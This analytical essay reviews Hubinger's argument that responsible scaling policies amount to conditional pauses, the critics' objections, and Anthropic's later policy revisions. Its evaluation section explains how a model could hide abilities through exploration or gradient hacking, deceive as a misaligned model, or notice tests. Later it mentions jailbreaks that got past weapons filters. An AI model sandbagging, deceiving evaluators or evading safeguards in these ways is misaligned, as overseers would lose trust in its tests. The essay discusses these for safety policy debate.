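# Evan Hubinger's "RSPs are pauses done right" and what became of the conditional pause

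## Hubinger's argument that scaling policies are a form of pause

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI developer states what AI capabilities it can handle safely and what it will do if its models exceed them. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued that such policies were the workable form of the pause in developing the most powerful systems that many people worried about AI had been demanding since the spring. Under his proposal, developers would promise to stop when their models reached certain dangerous abilities, and governments would then turn the promise into law. Many of those who wanted development to stop at once doubted that a company would keep such a promise or that governments would make it binding.

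The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a well-known open letter of 22 March that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter defined precisely where the pause should begin, but for its end it gave only a six-month minimum and no test of whether the protocols were good enough for training to resume.

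A halt like this is an unconditional pause, which begins at once or on a set date, whatever current models can do. A conditional pause begins only when a stated condition holds, such as a model having a dangerous capability without matching safeguards. For example, a regulator might require a developer to stop once its model can do 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself to new machines, with 80% reliability, and not resume until the developer can show that the associated risks will not arise.

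By September 2023 people concerned about AI risk were openly arguing over whether to ask for a conditional or an unconditional pause. Supporters of the conditional pause pointed out that a later halt would give safety researchers more capable models to study. They guessed that it would also last longer, because the will to pause should grow as the evidence of danger became clearer. They also guessed that it would attract wider support, because nobody would have to give up something they were already doing. They granted that an unconditional pause is easier to explain, harder to game and less likely to come too late.

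ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had meanwhile worked out how a conditional pause could work inside a company. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to deploy or scale further until those measures improve. A good policy would name the limits, the protections, the testing procedure and the response, including readiness to pause, and would give outsiders some way to check all of it. For example, if a model could help someone build a bioweapon, the developer would need enough security to stop terrorists from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and would build no more models of that kind until it had such security.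 For capabilities that could cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit to an indefinite pause.

METR also suggested an escape clause for a developer that had tried every other way to restrain reckless competitors, including advocating intensively for regulation. In some scenarios, such a developer might keep scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

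Anthropic (2023) published the first policy of this type on 19 September. The policy sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens, and set required safeguards for each level. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. The company also committed to pause whenever its ability to scale exceeded its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

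Hubinger published *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) less than four weeks later, on 14 October, and began by declaring a conflict of interest. Hubinger worked at Anthropic on "model organisms of misalignment", meaning models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, in order to study it, and had helped draft Anthropic's RSP. Before that, Hubinger had spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. Hubinger later became more closely involved with the policy, and on the podcast AXRP, in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), described a second duty of stress-testing whether Anthropic's evaluations cover all the threats and whether its safeguards suffice. As part of the release of Claude 3, the team sent a report to the company's board and its Long-Term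 Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake that will eventually control the board. Because Hubinger helped write the policy that the post defends, the post's optimism about companies should be checked against what they later did.

### What tests can establish

An RSP is only as good as the tests that trigger it, and Hubinger divides these into two kinds. A capabilities evaluation tests whether a model could do some task if it were trying to, such as replicating itself without human help. A safety evaluation tests under what circumstances the model would try, such as whether it would ever attempt to talk people out of shutting it down. Hubinger held that developers could already do capabilities evaluations reliably, given fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and a lot of careful engineering, but nobody yet knew how to do reliable safety evaluations.

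The difference comes from what fine-tuning can and cannot reveal, which Hubinger had worked out in earlier writing. An evaluator who only asks a model questions has to assume that it isn't recognising the test and changing its answers accordingly. Training the model on the task removes much of this worry, since training should remove any tendency to fail deliberately. With reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, a model could still avoid ever succeeding, so that there is nothing to reward. This is called exploration hacking. With fine-tuning on worked examples similar to the test questions, the model could hide an ability only by gradient hacking, which means arranging its own thinking so that training fails to change it in the intended way. Hubinger expected gradient hacking to stay difficult until models were well into the superhuman range.

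But once evaluators have trained a model to do something, they can't tell from its behaviour whether it would have done so unprompted. Fine-tuning therefore helps them test what a model could do, but hardly helps them test what it would do. For the second question, Hubinger proposed an understanding-based evaluation, which developers would pass by showing that they understand how a model works well enough to rule out hidden dangers. Hubinger was most concerned about deceptive alignment, where a model pursues some other goal and behaves well in training and testing because doing so serves that goal for now. No such evaluation existed. Hubinger wanted one that did not favour any single research method and that demanded more understanding as models grew more capable, but found the existing candidates inadequate. Causal scrubbing, for example, checks an explanation of a model's behaviour by disturbing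 the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. As Hubinger understood it, a developer could pass by claiming that the whole model is relevant to everything.

Anthropic's first policy illustrates what a capabilities evaluation involved in practice. The company listed five sample tasks for testing autonomy, including setting up a fake version of its own API to steal access keys and writing a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent across undefended machines. Each task would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks met the warning threshold. Testers would use a version of the model trained for maximum helpfulness, so that they would not mistake a refusal for an inability.

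Anthropic committed to evaluating a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) and to setting the warning threshold low enough to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute before the dangerous level. If a model reaches the threshold at compute *C*, the danger begins at 6*C*. A model just under *C* at one check will be just under 4*C* at the next, where the testers will catch it with a factor of about 1.5 to spare. This works if capability grows fairly smoothly with compute and the testers find a capability when it is there.

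Hubinger's confidence looks weakest on the second "if". Anthropic conceded in the same policy that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do. A year later, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) rated it "extremely likely" that current evaluations would overlook important threats or fail to draw out a model's full abilities. The same paper allows that evaluators can overcome some of these limits if they have access that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning or models without safety training, which is the approach Hubinger had in mind. The claim of reliability is easier to defend if it is about what careful testers could achieve than if it describes the tests companies were running.

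Hubinger's pessimism about safety evaluations has held up better. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which makes traditional safety evaluations much less informative.

### The success story

Hubinger then described one way things could go well, which he cautioned was not necessarily a forecast. AI laboratories first publish commitments to stop scaling when their models reach particular capability thresholds, and to resume only when they meet particular targets for safety, alignment or security. While models are still fairly weak, the laboratories rely almost entirely on capabilities evaluations, because a model that cannot take over poses no takeover risk even if it is misaligned. The safety measures in the policies at this stage mostly address theft and misuse.

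Every policy says openly that nobody yet knows what evidence would show that a model capable of takeover is safe. Hubinger wanted this gap to stay visible, as "an explicitly empty hole" for later research to fill. Earlier, he had worried that regulators and companies might settle on purely behavioural tests as the standard of safety. Once passing those tests meant being safe, it could be nearly impossible to get laboratories to put real effort into avoiding deception. Anthropic left such a hole in its first policy when it declined to define ASL-4. It promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model, and offered only a rough guess at what the level might require. The guess included enough progress in interpretability and related research to make an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe.

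In Hubinger's scenario, governments next see a working system at the laboratories and base hard regulation on it. The following step requires the most scientific progress. By the time regulators must specify what a developer has to prove about a model capable of takeover, researchers have "clearly solved" understanding-based evaluation, and governments require developers to pass it before they can proceed. A laboratory at this point may make enough progress in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, to pass the evaluation. Otherwise it stays blocked and has a strong incentive to move money and people from scaling into interpretability until it can pass.

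In this scenario, the hardest pause therefore comes after the law is in place. Voluntary commitments have to suffice only in the early years, when the thresholds are lower and the safeguards mostly concern security and misuse prevention. If the law is late, voluntary commitments have to cover the hardest pause too.

The scientific step also has a timing problem, because interpretability has to mature before models become capable of takeover. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete model understanding in favor of work it could test on current models against concrete safety goals. This suggests that Hubinger's gate was still a long way from existing two years after he proposed it. However, one team's change of plan does not make an understanding-based evaluation impossible, and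 such an evaluation might not need complete understanding.

Hubinger expected none of this to happen by itself, and gave the pause movement a list of things to push for. In October 2023 Anthropic was the only laboratory with an RSP, so the others needed pressure to write one. The policies had to include capabilities evaluations that use fine-tuning, some assurance that the developer would not skimp on them (such as an external auditor), and the empty hole. Governments then had to make RSPs mandatory for all laboratories, ideally in a stronger form, and add understanding-based evaluations once these worked. Hubinger worried most about the last item, but thought it would be easy to sell because most people already find it reasonable to expect a company to understand what its AI is doing.

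### Why start with the companies

Hubinger also prefers RSPs because "enact an RSP" is a concrete request that a laboratory or government can act on. He thinks a call for a pause leaves them unsure what policy anyone wants, since nobody really favoured the six-month version. An RSP is also clearly tied to risk, because it takes effect only when a model shows a capability that could do harm. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can easily accept it, because if they are right, no model will reach the thresholds. Advocates of open-source AI can accept it too, since they could keep releasing models below a certain capability level, though Hubinger would set that level lower for open models because they are easier to misuse.

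The other reasons are empirical predictions, and events could bear them out or refute them.

One argument is that early wins make later wins easier. In an earlier post, *AI coordination needs clear wins*, Hubinger had argued that influence grows with successful use, citing research that US presidents' victories in Congress tend to make later victories easier. On this view, even an RSP with acknowledged gaps is worth having as something to build on. It is a guess that the same pattern holds for a loose movement of researchers and campaigners.

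Hubinger also argued that voluntary standards make a good base for law. Governments, Hubinger wrote, are very good at dealing with cases where "80% of the players" have committed to safety standards and the rest are charging ahead, because there is an obvious remedy, which is to make the rest do what the majority already does. Hubinger called this one of the historically most effective ways to shape regulation, but gave no historical example. The prediction fails if most developers don't adopt serious policies, or if governments don't want to act on the remaining few.

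Hubinger also predicted that laboratories and governments would give up possible future value more readily than value they already have. The strictest parts of an RSP apply only to models that do not exist yet, so developers should find them easier to accept. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning developers should find those parts harder to keep once a model reaches the threshold, because they would then be giving up value they already have.

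Hubinger's last prediction, a technical one, was that most dangerous capabilities would be highly correlated, so that a model strong in one would be strong in the others. It would then matter little which capabilities evaluators measured, and they could choose the ones that policymakers find most alarming and easiest to grasp. Hubinger noted that researchers can test the correlation directly and said that if it did not hold, "we can change course".

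### Every pause needs an ending

Hubinger's post calls RSPs "pauses done right" because they can set out the conditions for ending a pause. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably has a resumption condition in mind, meaning something a developer must show before it may continue. On Hubinger's argument, they should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. Someone with no resumption condition wants a stop. Hubinger sympathised with that wish but thought it not yet realistic, because it asks laboratories and governments to give up too much present value, has no visible tie to a specific risk and offers no early wins. Hubinger thought the best way to bring about even a full stop would be through RSPs, by setting thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet.

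Formally, this is right. An unconditional pause is a conditional pause whose trigger is at or below the current state of the art. But the translation leaves open who decides that a condition has been met, and a company could not certify some of the proposed conditions for itself. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for help with framing its account of RSPs, described a pause that would end when it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and would resume before the risk became more than negligible. He thought it plausible that this sequence of halts and small steps could last for decades. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting the ban that no evaluation team could test: broad scientific consensus that development can be done safely,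 and strong public support for it.

| | Trigger | Resumption condition | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023 letter) | Immediate, for training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, to be spent on shared and audited safety protocols | The laboratories jointly; governments if they delay |
| Conditional pause (Hubinger's RSPs) | A model reaches a capability threshold before the matching safeguards are ready | The safeguards meet their targets; for models capable of takeover, the developer passes an understanding-based evaluation | Each developer at first, then governments |
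| Indefinite stop | Immediate, or an RSP threshold | None, or one that is essentially impossible to meet | Governments; on Hubinger's route, through mandatory RSPs |

Hubinger's post opens by calling pause advocacy "great" because it builds public support for regulation. In replies to readers, Hubinger welcomed people who made strong demands and only wanted the demands to be more specific. Hubinger also did not advise campaigners against petitioning governments. On this account, the two camps differed in how concrete their requests were, regardless of whom they addressed.

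Hubinger's plan included mandatory rules from the start, and he did not claim that voluntary policies would be enough. METR did not state on its page that they would be insufficient until 26 October 2023, twelve days after Hubinger's post, when it responded to readers who feared it was offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation. In early 2025 a commenter looking back at *RSPs are pauses done right* wrote that the slogan was wrong for voluntary RSPs but could be roughly right for RSPs under international regulation, and wished the post had emphasized the difference more. Hubinger replied that it had done so about as strongly as possible, since government regulation was the second step of the plan.

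## What pause advocates objected, and the replies

Most objections to Hubinger's post appeared within two weeks, many in the comments beneath it. They came largely from people who shared his fears about AI but doubted that RSPs would lead to a pause.

### Whether a pause needs an end date

Hubinger had told pause advocates to write down what would end their pause. Several replied that nobody could do that yet. One commenter wanted AI development to resume once scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build human-level AI without a large risk of extinction. The commenter argued that nobody can turn that condition into a benchmark today, so a pause has to stay vague for technical reasons.

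Replying to *RSPs are pauses done right*, a commenter, aaguirre, objected to the presumption that a pause will be temporary. Developers might reach a point where nobody knows how to make the next generation of systems safe, and might already have reached it. aaguirre also argued that a company that pauses until it believes its models are safe faces the same competitive pressure that made it scale, so it should have to convince an outside body before it resumes. aaguirre said the 2023 letter had asked for this, though the letter names no outside body that must give permission.

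Another reader defended the letter by estimating expected deaths. The reader did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk of extinction below 1% for each tenfold increase in training compute, and with eight billion people alive, a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths per increase. The reader accepted that the criteria for ending a pause might look much like RSPs, but wanted scaling to stop until internationally acceptable criteria were in place.

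Hubinger asked how much longer than six months such a pause would last, and when, if ever, it would end. He thought laboratories and governments had nothing to enact without an answer. Greg Colbourn, another commenter, found this "quite enraging". He thought "Stop building bigger AIs!" was a clear enough request, and that people could decide later whether and how to restart. He compared laboratories that claimed not to understand the request to fossil fuel companies claiming not to know how to limit climate change.

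Colbourn is right that a company can stop training larger models without knowing when it may begin again. Hubinger had no end condition for the most dangerous case either, since his ideal RSP doesn't specify what a developer must show about a model capable of takeover. The main difference is that, while nobody can specify this, developers would wait under a moratorium but keep scaling under an RSP until a test result required them to stop, so the case for RSPs depends heavily on the tests.

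### Dangers nobody thought to test for

An RSP takes effect when testers detect a capability and realise it is dangerous, and one critic pointed out that they can fail at either. For example, if no tester had thought of asking models to reason step by step, testers would have underestimated what the models could do. The critic concluded that a developer needs both good tests for every problem anyone has thought of and strong evidence that no other problem could cause a catastrophe, and should pause if it can't get that evidence.

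The AI researcher David Krueger raised a related objection to Hubinger's claim that capabilities evaluations can be reliable. He argued that people often and unpredictably discover new ways to draw out a model's abilities, and that a model connected to tools and other software may do far more than the model alone. Testers are competing with the ingenuity of everyone else in the world, even though they have privileged access.

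Hubinger conceded that "probably my original statement there was too strong", but thought the problem was manageable for three reasons. Techniques like step-by-step reasoning had so far added little compared with scaling. Evaluators could test models directly for abilities that would make such techniques more powerful, such as correcting their own errors. And a developer could keep its largest model in-house, or share it only with a few partners whose software it could also test, which an RSP could require once a model became good enough at correcting itself.

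The first reason has become much less convincing. From late 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, and performance on hard problems improved greatly. The in-house option still works, but a company that chooses it must give up most of the revenue from its best model.

Another commenter disputed Hubinger's prediction that dangerous capabilities would be highly correlated. The commenter argued that companies trying to pass the tests would suppress the abilities the tests measure, and those abilities would then stop being a good guide to the rest. Hubinger had said that researchers could check the correlation, but they would have to keep checking it after companies began training against the tests.

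Hubinger relied on understanding-based evaluations to catch dangers that nobody had thought of and every other test had missed. Critics objected that no such evaluation existed. Hubinger replied that nobody yet knows how to make AI go well, so every success story has to assume a solution to some unsolved problem. He called it "extremely unfair" to fault his story for this without offering another.

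That is a good defence of telling the story, but it doesn't show that scaling should continue while the problem is unsolved. One critic suggested putting the requirement into RSPs immediately. To meet it, a developer would first have to design a test of understanding and get it approved, for instance by two of three named researchers. Hubinger thought companies could too easily game any test set up now, and preferred to leave that part of the RSP openly blank. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* feared that people under pressure for results would fill such blanks with "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself".

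Hubinger wanted governments to make understanding-based evaluations mandatory once they worked, but the critic wanted them required before models became dangerous, even if nobody had invented them yet. In that case no developer could pass, and the result would be a pause. This part of the objection holds up best, because Hubinger's scenario works only if researchers develop the evaluations in time.

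### The ideal policy and the published one

One commenter worried that policymakers would hear about an ideal RSP and assume the existing one matched it. The commenter's ideal policy would promise, say, five specific tests for ten specific capabilities, and state in advance which results would stop scaling and which safeguards would then allow it to continue. The commenter thought Anthropic had left most of that for later and was asking for trust in the meantime. This slightly understates the policy's detail, since Anthropic had published sample tasks and a pass mark for autonomy, but it is accurate about ASL-4, the level at which takeover becomes a concern.

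Another reader answered that Anthropic and METR had not written a better policy because nobody knew how to. The critic agreed that this was a hard open problem, but argued that if nobody can write a good enough RSP, people who talk to governments should say so, and should say that a pause might have to last decades. The critic also thought that the chance of a moratorium depended partly on what respected groups said about it, and would fall the more often they called it unrealistic.

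In the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one speaker also objected to the name, saying it implies that a company can scale responsibly and will keep scaling by default. The speaker proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead, in which companies would simply state when they would stop and when they would resume, so that outsiders could criticise the conditions. The other speaker preferred this name too, although it leaves out the safeguards a company must build to continue.

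The first speaker doubted that even this would be enough, because a test for resuming has to remain meaningful after companies with billions or trillions of dollars at stake have tried to pass it. Writing such a test is much harder than recognising roughly when models become dangerous. Both speakers described Anthropic's policy as an IOU on the most important questions. They put the chance that Anthropic would write ASL-4 evaluations and some specific safeguards within two years at roughly 60%, assuming no model reached ASL-3 first.

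Hubinger said he "definitely" shared the fear that governments would find inadequate RSPs plausible, and that he had written the post partly to attract public scrutiny and pressure that might prevent that. He also agreed that a moratorium or licensing regime would be great. But he defended his title, which he took to mean that RSPs were, as far as he knew, the right way to do a pause.

METR's revisions suggest that the critics had a point about how supporters presented RSPs. ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices*, the September version of the page, described RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted moratoriums and people who thought it too early to worry. It also said that adopting one should be a reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify" when scaling becomes too dangerous. By the end of October, METR had replaced "middle ground" with "broad appeal"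 and said that an RSP should "ideally" signal how likely a developer was to notice the danger.

### Risk limits without numbers

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, by Simeon Campos (posting as simeon_c, 2023), compared RSPs with ISO 31000, an international risk management standard for any kind of organisation. Under such a standard, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and reduces the risks until they fall below that limit. After that it monitors the risks and reports on them. Campos thought capabilities evaluations were useful for monitoring but objected that RSPs used them in place of the earlier steps.

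Nuclear power regulation sets a numerical limit on risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage frequency of no more than one in 10,000 years. American utilities ask for one in 100,000, and the best plants now operating achieve about one in a million. People can check and dispute these numbers. A hundred reactors at the regulator's limit should together have about one damaged core per century, so if accidents happen much more often, an estimate was wrong.

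Anthropic's policy, by contrast, described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to be able to survive in the real world on its own. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He did not think the company could show that the chance was below one in a thousand, and he found even one in a hundred alarming. If a model did survive on its own, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

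METR's sample threshold for bioweapons has a similar gap. It applies when a model lets most people with a life sciences degree do about as well as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model helped only 10% of these graduates. That question can't be answered without a stated limit on the risk, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity.

Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew to estimate the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Some gave answers above 1%, and the highest was 5%. Even 1% is a hundred times the frequency that the nuclear regulator accepts for damage to one reactor core, a far smaller disaster. An informal poll is weak evidence about the size of the risk, but it shows that informed people could read the same policy and still think the remaining risk enormous.

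Another fault is that RSPs include no systematic search for risks. They test for a few named dangers, whereas serious nuclear accidents have tended to surprise the engineers. Campos noted that the engineers at Chernobyl had not thought the accident was possible. He also thought RSPs neglected dangers that arise when several capabilities interact. A systematic search would not find every unknown danger, but it would give developers a procedure for looking.

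Engineers can calculate failure rates for reactors because they know how reactors work. Nobody understands large language models that well, so equivalent figures for them would mostly be expert guesses. Campos replied that a developer that cannot estimate a risk has already failed to manage it. He added that the nuclear industry began making such estimates when its own accidents were rare and poorly understood, and became more careful by making them. He proposed that independent experts publish estimates for ASL-3 systems, including the yearly chance that particular states would steal one. He also admitted that experts from other industries consider the ISO standards themselves weak.

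Hubinger found the critique "very frustrating" because he already agreed that current RSPs were insufficient. He was concerned with whether enacting RSPs now would make better regulation easier to pass later. Campos had argued that there would be too little time to correct weak rules. Hubinger thought this would be true only if extremely powerful AI was very close, and he expected many more opportunities to legislate as AI became more important to the economy.

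This reply does not refute Campos's technical criticism. Hubinger was defending RSPs as a first draft, and a draft with no numerical limits is useful only if someone later improves it.

### Whether it was honest to back RSPs

The angriest objection was about candour. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour described reasoning they had repeatedly met among people working on AI safety. These people thought that stopping AI progress would be best but was infeasible, and that asking for it would damage their credibility on feasible measures. So they kept quiet about it, without saying anything outright false. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false.

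Leahy and Alfour also said that RSPs had damaged the case for a halt. When they asked politicians and others for one, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. They said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the company's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They singled out Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the intellectual content of RSPs, for "the loudest silence".

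A sympathetic commenter offered an example from outside the RSP debate. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman talked about jobs. After another witness, Gary Marcus, objected that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said he most feared causing "significant harm to the world". The commenter considered this a lie of omission.

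Others replied that backing a second-best policy is not lying. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. One commenter asked whether most people at the laboratories and funders held the belief that Leahy and Alfour attributed to them, and worried that people would start treating genuine disagreement as secret dishonesty. In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, one of the two was not persuaded by the argument that lies of omission are not lies.

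Christiano had in fact published his views the same day, as a commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post pointed out. He thought that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause, including a moratorium on producing some computing hardware, could significantly reduce catastrophic risk. He found the case for a pause in the West alone less clear, because development might move to countries with laxer rules, and hardware would keep accumulating and allow faster progress afterwards. He wrote that if governments shared his view of the risk, they should already be adopting rules that would often cause temporary pauses in practice. He also said voluntary action by companies was not enough.

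Three days later Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. His pause would cover general improvements in AI capabilities, the algorithms behind them and the production of more training hardware. He was much less sure about the partial pauses that campaigning might produce. He guessed that a US law against training runs beyond the current state of the art, with broad public support, would probably be good, but that an inconsistently enforced executive order that the next president was likely to cancel would be bad, partly because developers might race ahead once it ended. He thought regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

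Karnofsky also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Colbourn wondered how far this explained why Karnofsky supported RSPs despite such grave fears. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller questioned the premise that a pause was infeasible, since surveys suggested considerable public support for a strictly enforced global one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, doubted that this support would extend to a long halt in hardware production, which would probably mean dismantling companies like Nvidia.

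These statements make it hard to accuse Christiano or Karnofsky of hiding a wish for a global pause. The complaint about how RSP supporters portrayed moratoriums is stronger, and METR's decision to drop the phrase "middle ground" supports it. Karnofsky himself saw a risk that people would interpret his lack of campaigning for a pause as opposition to one.

### The plan and its second step

The two sides were by now fairly close on the main point, since the leading supporters of RSPs all said that voluntary policies would not be enough. The commenter who in early 2025 judged Hubinger's slogan wrong for voluntary RSPs also explained why the plan looked worse than it had in 2023. If very powerful AI was only a few years away, 80% of companies were unlikely to have a reasonable RSP in time. Even Anthropic had not added ASL-4 requirements after about a year and a half. Even if enough companies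 had good policies, the political climate made durable regulation of American companies doubtful. The EU's AI Act came closest, but the EU had limited leverage over American companies.

Hubinger replied that regulation had been the second step all along. That is an accurate reading of the post, though the commenter still thought the title misleading. His reply does not address the newer worry that the second step might not happen.

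Two factual questions remain: whether a company would stop when its own policy required it to, and whether governments would turn such policies into law.

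## Whether a company would stop itself: Anthropic's record

Within two weeks of Hubinger's post, people were arguing over whether Anthropic had promised anything. A critic complained that the company's RSP did not make clear when it would pause, for how long, or what would let it continue. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", since Anthropic had printed the commitment in bold on the second page, and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes".

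Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, sided with the critic. The only conditions Anthropic had spelled out concerned security, and Habryka saw these as a checklist the company could complete whenever it chose. Completing it might be expensive, but he could not imagine Anthropic wanting to continue scaling and being unable to. Hubinger replied that if a model approached ASL-3 before the security was ready, Anthropic would have to stop until it was. He granted that this was a "relatively weak commitment" as pauses go, and that a lot depended on how Anthropic would define ASL-4.

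Habryka and Hubinger took their disagreement to a prediction market on whether the security commitments Anthropic had made by October 2023 would stop it from scaling for a month or more. They would decide the answer together, and if they disagreed they would ask five named people in turn, including Karnofsky and Christiano. If Anthropic replaced its commitments with ones that were not strictly stronger, Habryka would resolve the market as "No", because the originals would not have mattered. Traders put the chance of a pause at 35% at one point and 11% at another. One trader thought a token pause of a month or two was fairly likely, but gave only about a 5% chance of a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems.

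### How the commitment changed before 2026

Hubinger was right about the wording of version 1.0. Anthropic promised to stop training before a model became more capable than the company's security could handle, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. If a model had already passed the next level during training, the company would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also wrote that catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not excuse such risk from its own.

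The policy made one exception, for an "extreme emergency". If, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments. More importantly, the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the commitment would last only as long as the board was willing to keep it.

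In October 2024 Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy, which removed some of the fixed triggers. The autonomy tasks, which had been a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards in the first policy, now only prompted more testing, because Anthropic no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3. The company also dropped the sixfold safety buffer, which it did not think the science of evaluation could support, and replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds.

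Anthropic also admitted that some of its evaluations in the first year had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step). Hubinger's critics had used this omission as a hypothetical example of how testers might underestimate a model. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, but the lapse counts against Hubinger's claim that developers could already do these evaluations reliably.

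Anthropic made two smaller revisions shortly before the first threshold. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define the next level's evaluations by the time it built models at the current level. Hubinger had relied on that promise when he told Habryka that conditions beyond ASL-3 were coming. Anthropic said that capability thresholds do not fall into neat groups, and it did add thresholds for more advanced weapons and AI research abilities. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. It argued that the danger at this level came mostly from many people misusing an unguarded model, and much less from theft.

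By then the escape clause, once an exception for rogue states, had also widened to cover ordinary competition. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in asking the US government to regulate. METR's model clause had allowed an exception only as a last resort.

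Anthropic still had a duty to pause after these changes. If it could not protect a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which safeguards were missing. It would also stop training models of equal or greater ability until its security was ready.

### The first threshold and the grey zone

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model could give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the background to the forecasting question *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*. Anthropic's policy set that ability as a threshold and required the company to treat a model as having crossed it if in doubt, so Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards at launch.

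This is roughly how a conditional pause is supposed to work, since a company that prepares early enough never has to stop. By this time Holden Karnofsky had joined Anthropic to work on the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credited the RSP with making the company's models harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help) on weapons topics. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and he doubted they would have without a public commitment. He was unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

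Habryka thought even this success was overstated, arguing that someone serious about building a weapon could get past the safeguards with about ten hours' work. Another commenter replied that the result he cited concerned a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 filters did not cover, and a member of the team behind it confirmed this. The same team had since got past the biological filters in something like 40 person-hours, and Anthropic had patched the weakness. The safeguards evidently made misuse harder, but by less than the word "robust" suggests.

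More than nine months after the activation, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, developers have already released more powerful models.

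Suppose that models improve steadily. At some level *L*, a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, and at some higher level *H*, the evidence is strong enough to convince most outsiders that the risk is high. Karnofsky calls the range between them the "grey zone". METR's original escape clause made sense if *L* and *H* were close together, because a developer using it was supposed to announce immediate catastrophic dangers and campaign for action on them. If *L* and *H* are far apart, a developer that pauses at *L* has to wait, perhaps for years, while its competitors carry on towards *H*.

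Anthropic still had a stop signal in the grey zone, because it had a rule for doubtful cases and followed it. But Anthropic could not use that signal to persuade anyone else. In biology, its evidence became less reassuring but did not convincingly show danger. This is a serious problem for the argument that a later pause would attract more support because the evidence would be clearer by then.

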